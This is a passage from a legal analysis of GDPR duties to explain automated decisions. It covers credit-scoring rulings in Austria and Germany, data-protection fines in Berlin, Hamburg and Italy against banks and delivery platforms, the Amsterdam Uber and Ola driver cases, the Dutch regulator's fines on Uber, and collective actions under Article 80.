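Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since narrowed the group of people who can demand an explanation. Since December 2025, it has held that Article 15(1)(h) applies only where there is a concrete automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. In June 2026, it applied this to a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments.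 The credit agency appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court set the judgment aside because the lower court had not established that the company had made any such decision about him.

The wording of Article 15(1)(h) supports the Supreme Administrative Court, because it refers to the decisions described in Article 22(1). But the words "at least in those cases" could also cover other profiling, and the strict reading puts customers in a difficult position because they may know neither how the agency calculated their score nor how the mail-order company used it. They can ask the agency who received the score and then ask the company how it used it, but that means two requests before they are entitled to an explanation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has made this easier with its presumption in favour of people who received an unfavourable decision. The complainant in the May 2025 case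 had very good scores, so he might have had trouble under either test.

The Supreme Administrative Court decided a second scoring case on the same day in June 2026. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that a consumer wanted the general statistics that an agency had combined with his age and place of residence to calculate his score. The court held that a score is personal data but that general economic statistics are not, even when used to calculate one person's score, so he could not obtain them through the ordinary right of access to his data. The court left open whether an agency must reveal them under Article 15(1)(h) as part of the logic involved. If agencies don't have to, a customer could learn that his postcode lowered his score without learning what the agency believes about the people who live there.

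## Fines for unexplained decisions in Germany and Italy

CK needed years of litigation to establish what explanation a credit agency owed her. A supervisory authority can act faster, because it can order a controller to change its practice and fine it. For breaches of data subjects' rights, the maximum fine is €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Authorities in Germany and Italy have used these powers against companies that did not adequately explain automated decisions, but they relied on different parts of the GDPR.

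### A credit card refusal in Berlin

According to *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI), a man applied to a bank for a credit card. The bank's program collected his personal details, income and occupation, added information from outside sources and rejected him without specific reasons. He doubted the result because he had a good SCHUFA credit score and a high regular income. When he asked the bank to explain, it described its scoring procedure in general terms and refused to tell him why it considered him a poor risk.

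He complained to the authority, which fined the bank €300,000. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023.

The authority found that the bank had breached the right of access in Article 15(1)(h), the principle of transparency in Article 5(1)(a) and the safeguards in Article 22(3). It cited the three provisions together, without matching each to a failure. But it reasoned that the customer could not tell which data and criteria had led to the refusal, and that without reasons specific to his case he had no meaningful way to challenge it. The Berlin authority thus inferred a duty to explain from the right to contest, well before the CJEU linked the two in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

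In the authority's view, a bank must tell a rejected applicant which data it used, which factors were decisive and how its criteria applied to the case, but the authority did not ask for the formula. The data may have mattered most to this applicant, because someone with a good score and a high income has reason to suspect a mistake in one of the bank's other sources and cannot look for it without knowing what those sources contained.

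BlnBDI also stated that people are entitled to an explanation of the decision reached after an assessment, which is almost the wording of Recital 71. Wachter and colleagues had warned in 2017 against fining companies for breaching a duty that appears only in a recital. The Berlin fine does not rest solely on such a duty, because the bank had also given a poor answer under Article 15, which is binding. Their objection would apply more directly to a bank that answers every access request properly but gives no reasons for its refusals.

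The authority would probably object to that practice too. It wrote that a bank must tell customers the decisive reasons for an automated refusal, and did not limit this duty to customers who ask. But it fined the bank for refusing to answer someone who had asked, so the case is weak support for a duty to give reasons unprompted.

When setting the fine, the authority considered the bank's high turnover and found that the bank had deliberately designed its application and information processes this way. It reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breach, had already changed its processes and promised further improvements. The bank accepted the fine, so no court had to decide whether Article 22(3) requires reasons.

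### Similar refusals in Hamburg

In September 2025, seven months after the CJEU's ruling, Hamburg's authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) describes facts similar to those of the Berlin case. A program had rejected credit card applications from several creditworthy customers. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to provide information and access. The fine made up almost two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines that the authority had imposed that year.

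The Hamburg authority gave no article numbers, but it referred to the duty to give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved when they request access, which is the language of Article 15(1)(h). Unlike the Berlin authority, it did not mention the right to contest. Relying on the right of access has been the simpler legal route since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because an authority then need not show that Article 22(3) contains an unwritten duty to explain decisions.

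Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that when software makes decisions about people, the organisation responsible must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way. This requires preparation, because a company that does not know why its program rejects people cannot explain a rejection when a customer asks.

The Hamburg company also accepted its fine. The authority reduced the amount considerably because the company had worked hard to improve how it handled such requests. Cooperating is sensible for the company, but it leaves the authorities' interpretation of the law untested.

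### What the Italian authority found at Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined two food delivery platforms in the summer of 2021. It had opened both investigations on its own initiative, not because a rider had asked for an explanation of an unfavourable automated decision.

Foodinho, the Italian company of the Glovo group, gave each rider an "excellence score". Riders with higher scores could book working hours before the others. The score was based on efficiency (35 per cent), work at busy times (35 per cent), customers' ratings (15 per cent), completed deliveries (10 per cent) and retailers' ratings (5 per cent). Efficiency included checking in on time and accepting an order within 30 seconds. A second program, Jarvis, assigned orders using information such as the rider's location and vehicle.

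Foodinho offered several defences:

- The score was not solely automated, because people had set its parameters.
- It had no significant effect, because it only determined priority when too many riders wanted the same hours, and some places remained open regardless of score.
- Even if Article 22 applied, the processing was necessary for the riders' contracts.
- Riders could exercise their rights through a chat in the app, an email address and help desks.

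The Garante accepted only the argument about contracts. It held that setting the parameters in advance did not make a person part of each later decision, and that the score had a significant effect because it determined access to work. It must be right about the parameters, because someone chooses the rules of every scoring program, and Article 22 would hardly ever apply if that counted as human involvement.

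Because the contract exception applied, Foodinho owed its riders the safeguards in Article 22(3). The Garante found no evidence that the company had set up the channels it described for this purpose, or that riders knew they could use them to challenge decisions. It treated the riders' ignorance as part of the breach, whereas Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had argued that a controller need not tell people about the right to contest. The Garante's view seems better, since people will not use a complaints procedure if they do not know it covers their complaint.

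The Garante dealt with explanation separately, under Article 13(2)(f). According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company's privacy notice did not mention the automated scoring and gave no meaningful information about its logic, importance or consequences. The Garante ordered Foodinho to correct the notice and to provide human intervention, a chance for riders to express their views and a way to contest decisions. These three safeguards did not include an explanation of individual decisions.

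It also ordered the company to check the accuracy of its algorithms regularly and to take measures against discriminatory use of ratings. The score counted only negative feedback from retailers and customers, so riders could lose points for bad ratings but not regain them with good ones. An individual rider might object to that rule but would have trouble showing that it harmed one group more than another, which the checks require the company to examine.

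### Deliveroo and the parent company's algorithm

Deliveroo's Italian company argued instead that its British parent controlled the profiling and that the Italian company itself was responsible only for matters such as signing up riders, supporting them and reporting to the tax authorities. The bank and the credit agency in the SCHUFA case had divided the work similarly.

Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) rejects this division. Deliveroo Italy entered data into the platform and used it to manage every stage of a delivery, so it was a controller and owed the riders the safeguards itself. A local company that uses its parent's software therefore has to obtain enough information to explain it. This is easier to demand of a company within a corporate group than of a bank that buys scores from an independent agency.

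Deliveroo had let its riders book shifts on Mondays at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00. Those who turned up reliably and worked on weekend evenings got the earlier times. The company told the Garante that it had stopped using this system in November 2020 and that riders' statistics no longer affected when they could book. But it did not explain how its current algorithm assigned orders.

The Garante found breaches of Articles 13 and 22(3), among others. It gave Deliveroo 60 days to tell riders precisely how the assignment system worked, including the types of data it used, and to set up the three safeguards. A rider who received few orders one evening could then learn from the notice that the system considers location and vehicle type, but not which of them explained why he received so few.

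Foodinho's fine was €2.6 million and Deliveroo's was €2.5 million. It is hard to tell from these figures how large a fine for ignoring Article 22(3) alone would be, because both companies had also broken rules on data storage, security and the monitoring of workers. Deliveroo could settle the case by paying half its fine within the time limit for an appeal, which gave it a good reason not to go to court.

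### The second Foodinho case

The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider, Sebastian Galassi, died following a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. The platform then sent his account a message saying it had been deactivated. Foodinho explained that an employee had deactivated the account by hand to prevent others from using it, and that the system had sent the message automatically and in error. The employee had to choose a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so the system recorded "other".

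Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out how Foodinho said it handled less exceptional cases. If the company suspected fraud or another problem that could lead to deactivation, it emailed the rider, suspended the account and allowed six days for a reply. Staff considered any reply and either restored or closed the account. If the rider did not reply, the company closed it. For lesser problems, such as a missing document or cash not paid in, the system automatically notified the rider and blocked the account until the rider had dealt with the problem and staff had checked. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861.

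This procedure favours the company on two matters that Article 22(3) leaves open. The rider has only six days to respond and cannot work in the meantime. The rider can answer with a photograph or a witness if the first email identifies the delivery that aroused suspicion, but can do little more than deny the accusation if the email mentions only potential fraud.

Riders had a similar difficulty with their ratings. They could see how many customers had given them a thumbs up or thumbs down, but could not connect a rating to a customer or an order. If they disagreed, they could send the support team a general objection. Protecting customers from angry riders would be a reason to withhold the details, but Foodinho could have disclosed the type of complaint without naming the customer.

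By 2023 the score had four components, with weights that varied by city. In Florence the number of deliveries counted for 45 per cent, customers' ratings for 33 per cent, work at busy times for 17 per cent and missed shifts for 5 per cent. The platform also adjusted each component to the range of results in the city. Suppose a rider's rating is 4.2, and the ratings of all riders in Florence run from 4 to 5. The platform stretches this range to run from 0 to 5, so the 4.2 becomes 1:

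(4.2 − 4) / (5 − 4) × 5 = 1

If the lowest rating in the city were 3, the same 4.2 would become 3. The difference is worth 0.66 points in the total score, before the platform adjusts the total in the same way and gives more weight to recent work. A rider's score can therefore fall because a few badly rated colleagues have left, even if customers rate the rider as before. An explanation that covered only the rider's own data would leave out the cause of the drop.

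In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, as QuotidianoPiù (2024) reported. The Garante also issued orders to the company and banned further use of facial recognition to check riders' identities.

### Where the authorities placed the duty to explain

The German cases and the Italian decisions of 2021 differ in what the authorities wanted the companies to explain, and to whom.

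| Case | Who had asked for reasons | Basis for the explanation | What the company had to explain | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2023 | One customer | Access, transparency and the right to contest | The reasons for his refusal | €300,000 |
| Hamburg, 2025 | Several customers | Information and access | The main reasons for the decisions | €492,000 |
| Foodinho, 2021 | Nobody | Information under Article 13 | The scoring system in general | €2.6 million, for many breaches |
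| Deliveroo, 2021 | Nobody | Information under Article 13 | The order assignment system in general | €2.5 million, for many breaches |

Much of the difference comes from how the cases began. An authority that inspects a platform on its own initiative starts with the notice that every rider receives, which can only describe the system. An authority handling a customer's complaint about a refusal starts instead with a specific decision that needs explaining. The Italian orders of 2021 are therefore poor evidence that the Garante would have accepted a general answer to a rider who asked about his own score.

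The Garante ordered the companies to let riders contest decisions, but it did not expressly require them to give reasons for each one. The Berlin authority thought a customer could not meaningfully contest a refusal without such reasons. On its view, a platform could introduce all three safeguards the Garante listed and still breach Article 22(3) if riders had to challenge their scores without knowing what had lowered them.

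## Uber and Ola drivers before the Amsterdam courts

Unlike the riders in the Italian cases, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola asked for explanations, and they sued in Amsterdam when the answers did not satisfy them. Most worked in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal. They had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data.

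In one case, four drivers challenged Uber's decisions to close their accounts for alleged fraud. In two others, one against Uber and one against Ola, drivers wanted their data and an explanation of the algorithms that managed their work. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that these drivers hoped to prove they were employees, which close control by software would help to show.

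The Amsterdam District Court ruled in all three cases in March 2021, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023. The two courts disagreed about most of the decisions at issue.

| Decision | District court, 2021 | Court of appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber closes an account for alleged fraud | Not solely automated | Solely automated and significant for three drivers, but not solely automated for the fourth |
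| Ola deducts money for an invalid ride | Solely automated and significant | The drivers had already won |
| Uber or Ola allocates rides | No significant effect shown | Covered by Article 22 |
| Ola profiles drivers' earnings or scores their risk of fraud | No significant effect shown | Covered by Article 22 |

The classification mattered because the Court of Appeal held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to information about a decision's logic only if Article 22 covers that decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, argues that this reading is too narrow and that the English and French versions of the GDPR, on which the court relied, also allow a broader one. Austria's supervisory authority adopted a broader reading in 2020, but the country's Supreme Administrative Court has since taken the narrow view.

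### Deductions, fares and fraud scores

Ola's computers imposed a financial penalty on drivers for rides they classed as invalid. The district court considered the penalty significant because it affected drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. It ordered Ola to disclose the main assessment criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could understand the deductions and check whether they were correct and lawful. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had previously recognised a right to such information.

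Drivers did not obtain the same for Ola's other systems. The district court accepted that earning profiles, irregularity detection and ride allocation had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but it found no proof of a legal or similarly significant effect. It rejected the claim about Uber's matching of drivers and passengers for much the same reason. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, Ola still had to give drivers access to anonymised passenger ratings and the information behind their earning profiles and fraud scores. This let drivers check the data that went into the program, but not find out how the program used it.

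The Court of Appeal judged significance over a longer period. Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger a driver carries, so the court treated the fares as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" for the driver's income (quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU*, 2023). If the system paid a driver 50p less per trip, the loss on each fare would be small, but a driver making 20 trips a day, 240 days a year, would lose £2,400 annually. The court's approach seems right, because a company could otherwise escape Article 22 by dividing one large decision into thousands of small ones.

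The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said the appeal judgments also brought ride allocation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores under Article 22. According to Worker Info Exchange, Ola used the fraud scores and earning profiles to allocate rides and fares, and neither company convinced the court that a person played a meaningful part in decisions on pay or allocation. The fraud scores resemble the credit scores in the SCHUFA case, which the CJEU decided eight months later, but Ola both produced the scores and acted on them, so a driver had only one company to ask about them.

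### The reviewers in Kraków

Uber did not deny that software had flagged the four drivers whose accounts it closed. *Uber judgment*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes a program called ERAF that used dozens of rules to look for fraud. Uber said that employees on its operational risk team in Kraków then investigated each case. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber's protocols required these employees to examine facts and circumstances beyond the software's output, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

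The district court accepted this account in 2021. The drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. Gellert and colleagues considered the case clear-cut because a team had taken the decisions.

On appeal, Uber's description of its procedure was no longer enough. The Court of Appeal wanted to know what the employees had contributed to these particular decisions, and it found several gaps:

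- Uber did not explain how the employees' review had influenced the outcome.
- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side.
- According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided whether to close the account for good.

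The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Turner (2023), who assisted the drivers, singles out this finding as a reversal of the 2021 ruling. Uber's own privacy notice gave the deactivation of users for fraud as an example of automated decision-making, which did not help its case.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had held a personal interview before closing the account, which the driver did not dispute, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

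The Article 29 Working Party had already required human review to be meaningful. The Court of Appeal also required Uber to produce evidence that its review was. A protocol records only what employees are supposed to do. If Uber had shown that the Kraków team cleared, say, 300 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged, the court would have had some reason to believe that the team made its own decisions.

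The court's reliance on whether the driver was heard is more debatable. Article 22(3) lists the chance to express a point of view among the safeguards for decisions that are solely automated, but the court used the lack of that chance to help decide whether the decisions were solely automated. An employee can review a file carefully without contacting the driver. In a fraud case, though, the file may look the same for a dishonest driver and an unlucky one, so an employee who never asks the driver has little to add to what the software flagged.

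This approach has the odd result that drivers whom a company interviews lose their claim to an explanation of the software under Article 15(1)(h), even if the software first flagged them. In this case the harm was limited, because Uber's message to the fourth driver described the behaviour it objected to, while its messages to the other three gave no details. The CJEU's later SCHUFA ruling might help a driver in the same position argue that the fraud flag was itself a decision, if the employees drew strongly on it, although that ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another.

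The court readily found that the deactivations significantly affected the drivers, who could no longer earn money through the app or recoup what they had invested in the work. The allegations could endanger their taxi licences, and Uber had written in August 2020 that it might notify the police in certain circumstances. Uber had also terminated their agreements, which was a legal effect.

In a separate case in 2021, the district court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week because it regarded the dismissals as solely automated (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The court ruled by default, however, so it did not test Uber's evidence of human review.

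### What the companies had to explain

The Court of Appeal took its standard largely from the Working Party's guidelines. Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each "on an aggregate level". The information also had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision.

The court repeated both phrases and so kept the guidelines' ambiguity between general information and individual reasons. Metikoš argues that the court in effect required companies to explain the decision itself. This must be right for the deactivations, because a driver could not tell from the average importance of dozens of fraud rules which one had led to his deactivation. For fares, a general account may be more useful. The driver with 20 trips a day receives 4,800 fares a year and is more likely to want to know what lowers them than to dispute a single fare.

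Worker Info Exchange reports that Uber had to explain how it used drivers' personal data and profiles to set fares and allocate rides. Drivers could also demand the internal profiles that the companies held on them, including tags about their performance. WageIndicator reports that, in the case about access to Uber's data, the company had one month from service of the order to comply or face penalties.

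Uber had argued that details of its anti-fraud processes were trade secrets, which competitors could exploit and dishonest drivers could use to avoid detection. According to BDK Advokati, the court noted that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others limits only the right to a copy of one's data, not the right to information about automated decisions. The court also considered the Dutch law implementing the GDPR, which allows a company to refuse access where this is necessary and proportionate to protect others. Metikoš explains that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

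The ruling was narrower than Worker Info Exchange's announcement that platforms could not rely on trade secrets to deny workers transparency. It prevented the companies from refusing outright to disclose information, but did not settle which details they could leave out.

### Uber's penalties and the secret threshold

The three successful drivers thought that Uber had still not told them enough, and the dispute returned to the district court. On 5 October 2023 the judge ruled for two of them. Uber had sent those drivers further information about the review by its employees, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated.

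ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* reports that Uber owed the drivers €4,000 for each day it failed to comply, which came to €584,000 after 146 days. The judge refused to cap the amount and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving an insight into its business and revenue model. Uber replied that the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the reviews. That did not answer the drivers, who wanted to know why the software had flagged them.

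The remaining driver had received an explanation of this, which the judge considered sufficient for the time being. According to the TechCrunch report *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), Uber told him that an automated rule had used the number of cancelled rides for which he received a fee, the number of rides he completed, and the ratio between cancelled and completed rides in a given period. The rule flagged possible fraud because he had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees within a short time.

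He also wanted to know the ratio at which Uber starts to suspect a driver. The judge let Uber keep it secret, accepting the company's argument that disclosure would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below the limit.

Suppose the driver had completed 60 rides in a week and collected a cancellation fee for 15 others. With Uber's explanation, he could check the 15 cancellations against his own records and contest any errors. He could also reply that he had spent the week at an airport, where delayed passengers often failed to appear, and so perhaps contest Uber's interpretation of the cancellations. But he could hardly contest the rule, because he could not tell whether 15 was slightly or far above the limit, whether Uber had applied the limit correctly, or whether the limit made sense for drivers who mostly work at airports.

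In October 2023, six months after winning their appeal, the other two drivers could not do even that. No court had yet examined whether Uber was right to accuse any of the three of fraud. The Ola drivers who had faced deductions were in a better position, at least in principle, because the 2021 order entitled them to the criteria they needed to check each deduction.

Uber's systems have since faced wider challenges. Claimants in a 2026 class action allege that its automated fares and ride allocation breach Article 22 altogether, according to a summons published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. The Dutch data protection authority has also fined Uber nearly €825 million in a case that included automatic deactivations, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

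### Amsterdam in 2023 and Luxembourg in 2025

The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the Court of Appeal's main idea that people must be able to understand the reasons for an automated decision about them, but the two courts differ on how a company should convey those reasons. The Amsterdam court asked for the weight of each factor at an aggregate level. The CJEU did not repeat this, and asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach a particular result. Under that standard, Uber would have to tell a driver which fraud rule flagged him, and a general description of its rules would not be enough.

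Uber's explanation to the driver with the cancellation fees identified the rule, but it is less clear whether it would satisfy the CJEU in other respects. The CJEU suggested counterfactuals for credit profiles. If Uber gave this driver one, for instance that it would not have flagged him for ten cancellations instead of 15, it would reveal roughly where the limit lies. The CJEU did not require such statements, so a court could still accept the explanation he received.

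The CJEU differs more sharply from the Court of Appeal on trade secrets. It allowed them to limit the explanation itself, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Appeal's view that the GDPR's exception protects only against handing over copies of data. A fraud limit probably qualifies as a trade secret, since it is valuable to Uber only while drivers do not know it. Under the CJEU's procedure, Uber would then have to submit the limit to a supervisory authority or court, which could check whether the driver had exceeded it even if it decided not to let him see the figure.

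## The French Uber drivers' complaint and who may act for affected persons

The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam did so in their own names. A larger group in France complained to a regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association. Their complaint led the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), to fine Uber three times. On 21 August 2026, the AP announced the third fine, of €824,990,000, because Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts automatically and told drivers too little about this.

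The LDH complained to the CNIL on behalf of 21 drivers on 12 June 2020, according to the decision on the first fine, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). Another 151 drivers joined later. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from apps, had assisted the drivers. Its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), dates the complaint to 2019 and says the association's research had shown that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or a chance to appeal.

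According to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), the drivers needed their login times, routes and customer comments to persuade French labour courts that they were employees, but Uber had made these data very hard to obtain and interpret. The CNIL reports that by 2021 the complaint also covered transfers of data outside the EU and automated decisions to disconnect drivers.

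Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border investigations. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the case fell to the Dutch authority (AP) rather than the CNIL. The AP began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It had to show its draft decisions to the other authorities concerned, and the CNIL kept the complainants informed. The drivers could complain in their own country and language, but the AP decided when to act on each part of the complaint.

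### The fines of 2023 and 2024

In December 2023 the AP fined Uber €10 million for obstructing drivers' access to their data and informing them poorly. To request their data, drivers had to open the app's menu and find the form under "Help", "Account and app issues" and then "Legal concerns". Uber argued that an average driver could manage the six clicks. The AP thought the number of steps and their unhelpful names together created too high a barrier. It also found that Uber sent the data in a form drivers could not easily use, and that its privacy statement was too vague about how long it kept their data and where it sent the data.

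None of these breaches concerned an automated decision, but a driver who cannot find the request form will not learn why software blocked him. In IAPP's *Netherlands' AP fines ride sharing company 10M euro* (2024), an Uber spokesperson describes a small number of "low impact" issues and says that the AP dismissed most of the drivers' claims. The AP did drop two breaches of Article 15 that its investigators had alleged, but it upheld the rest of their main findings.

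The second fine, of €290 million in July 2024, was 29 times the first. It concerned transfers of drivers' data to the United States, which had little to do with what the drivers most wanted to know. CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024) gives the period without proper safeguards as August 2021 to November 2023. The data included taxi licences, locations and, in some cases, criminal and medical records, according to *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber*, from the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Article 29 Working Party.

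### The fine for automatic deactivations

The third decision dealt with two kinds of deactivation between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Articles 22 and 13. The AP found that Uber had violated the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not informed drivers sufficiently about them, but had since stopped both violations.

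PPC Land reports that the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. She objected to how Uber made the decisions, so her objection would apply even to a driver who had cheated. Italy's Garante had let Foodinho rely on the contract exception. It is unclear why that exception did not help Uber, because neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared.

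The finding about information concerned only the general notice required by Article 13. The fine is therefore weak evidence that a driver who contests a deactivation must be given the reasons for it. It is much stronger evidence that a company cannot treat a temporary loss of income as too minor to fall under Article 22.

Uber called the fine disproportionate. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber told Reuters suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The claim about permanent deactivations contradicts the AP's finding about low ratings. It is also hard to reconcile with Uber's statement, reported by Gore-Langton (2026) in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by automated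 means alone.

Uber also said that few drivers were affected, because only 126 in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of the violations behind the first fine. On those figures, roughly one driver in a thousand lost an account that way that year, and the fine would come to about €6.5 million for each of them. But the 126 covers only one year and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected, so it is hard to judge whether the fine is out of proportion to the harm.

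The size of the fine depends heavily on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum, 4 per cent of turnover, would have been about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that. Uber has appealed, and is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024.

The drivers will receive none of this money, because fines go to the state. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who founded PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that the association was preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers. The LDH's lawyer, Jérôme Giusti, had said in 2024 that drivers were considering a group claim in the French courts.

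The AP's finding is not enough for such a claim, because the CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Claimants must also show damage. A driver who normally earns €120 a day and could not work for five days can show a loss of €600. Uber might reply that an employee who had reviewed the file would have suspended him too. To answer that, he needs to know why the software flagged him, so an explanation of the old decision could still help him get compensation.

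### Complaints and lawsuits under Article 80

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person mandate a non-profit body to complain to a supervisory authority, to challenge the authority in court and to sue the controller. The body can also claim compensation for the person if national law allows it. It must have objectives in the public interest and be active in protecting people's data. The LDH's complaint on behalf of 172 drivers is an example.

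Whether a trade union qualifies is less certain, since it exists mainly to serve its members. The CJEU has read the conditions broadly for consumer associations, accepting that protecting consumers can be closely connected with protecting their data. The same reasoning should apply to a union whose members work under an app that records every trip.

Article 80(2) also lets member states allow these bodies to complain and sue without anyone's mandate, but not to claim compensation. This is useful where the people affected do not know about a breach or are afraid to complain, as may well be true of drivers who depend on the company they would be accusing.

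Two CJEU judgments about Facebook show how much a state may allow under this option. Facebook offered free games from other companies in its "App Center", and users who started a game apparently agreed that the game's provider could obtain their data and post on their behalf. The federation of German consumer organisations thought Facebook had not informed users properly, and sued without acting for any particular user.

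In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20), decided in April 2022, the Court held that the GDPR permits a national law that lets such an association sue. The association does not have to name a person whose rights the company has infringed. It is enough that the processing is liable to affect the rights of identifiable people, whom the association can describe as a group.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked about another condition in Article 80(2), that the infringement must occur "as a result of the processing". A company that fails to inform people arguably breaks the law before it processes anything. In the second *Meta Platforms Ireland* judgment (C-757/22, July 2024), the CJEU held that a company's breach of its duty to give people clear information by the time it collects their data can satisfy the condition.

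That judgment concerned the purposes of the processing and the recipients of the data. Its reasoning should also cover the duty in Article 13(2)(f) to disclose automated decisions. In a country that has used the option, an association could then sue a bank whose privacy notice does not mention that software refuses loans. But the association could not use the suit to learn why the bank refused one customer, because it would not be acting for her and would have no right to see her file.

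The Representative Actions Directive (Directive 2020/1828), which has applied since June 2023, adds a way to seek compensation. It requires member states to let "qualified entities", usually consumer organisations, sue companies that harm consumers' collective interests by breaking any of a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR. The entities can ask a court to stop a practice or to award redress. Each state decides whether consumers there must opt in to a redress claim or are included unless they opt out.

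The directive covers only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it helps the customer who applied for a personal loan but not an Uber driver. Drivers who want to claim compensation together must rely on Article 80(1) or on national rules for collective claims. The Netherlands has had such rules since 2020, and they are not limited to consumers. It is disputed whether a body can use these rules to claim GDPR damages for people who never mandated it, because Article 80(2) does not mention compensation.

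| Who acts | Does the person have to agree? | Can they claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-profit body under Article 80(1) | Yes, by mandate | If national law allows it |
| A non-profit body under Article 80(2) | No, if the state has used the option | Not under Article 80(2) |
| A qualified entity under the 2020 directive, for consumers only | Not for an order to stop a practice; national rules apply to redress | Yes |
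| A lawyer under ordinary national law | Yes | Yes |

### How someone else can ask for a driver's data

Article 80 concerns complaints and lawsuits and does not mention requests to the controller itself, such as an access request under Article 15. Giannopoulou, Ausloos and colleagues (2022), in *Intermediating data rights exercises*, argue that ordinary civil law allows a person to mandate someone else to make these requests, although the GDPR does not expressly regulate such mandates.

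Suppose Uber blocks a driver's account and he asks a lawyer or a union for help. He signs a mandate that names the representative and Uber, lists the rights it covers and states where Uber should send its reply. The representative then asks Uber for the driver's data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the block, and encloses the mandate and enough details for Uber to find the account.

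Uber has to check that the request concerns the right driver and that he has authorised it. A mistake on either could give his location history to a stranger. The EDPB's draft guidelines on the right of access said that controllers must "be able to demonstrate" the authorisation (quoted in Association of Finnish Collection Agencies, 2022). The association, which represents companies that hold files on people's debts, asked for examples of what would count. Examples would help because a mandate drafted only for a lawsuit may not clearly cover a request for data.

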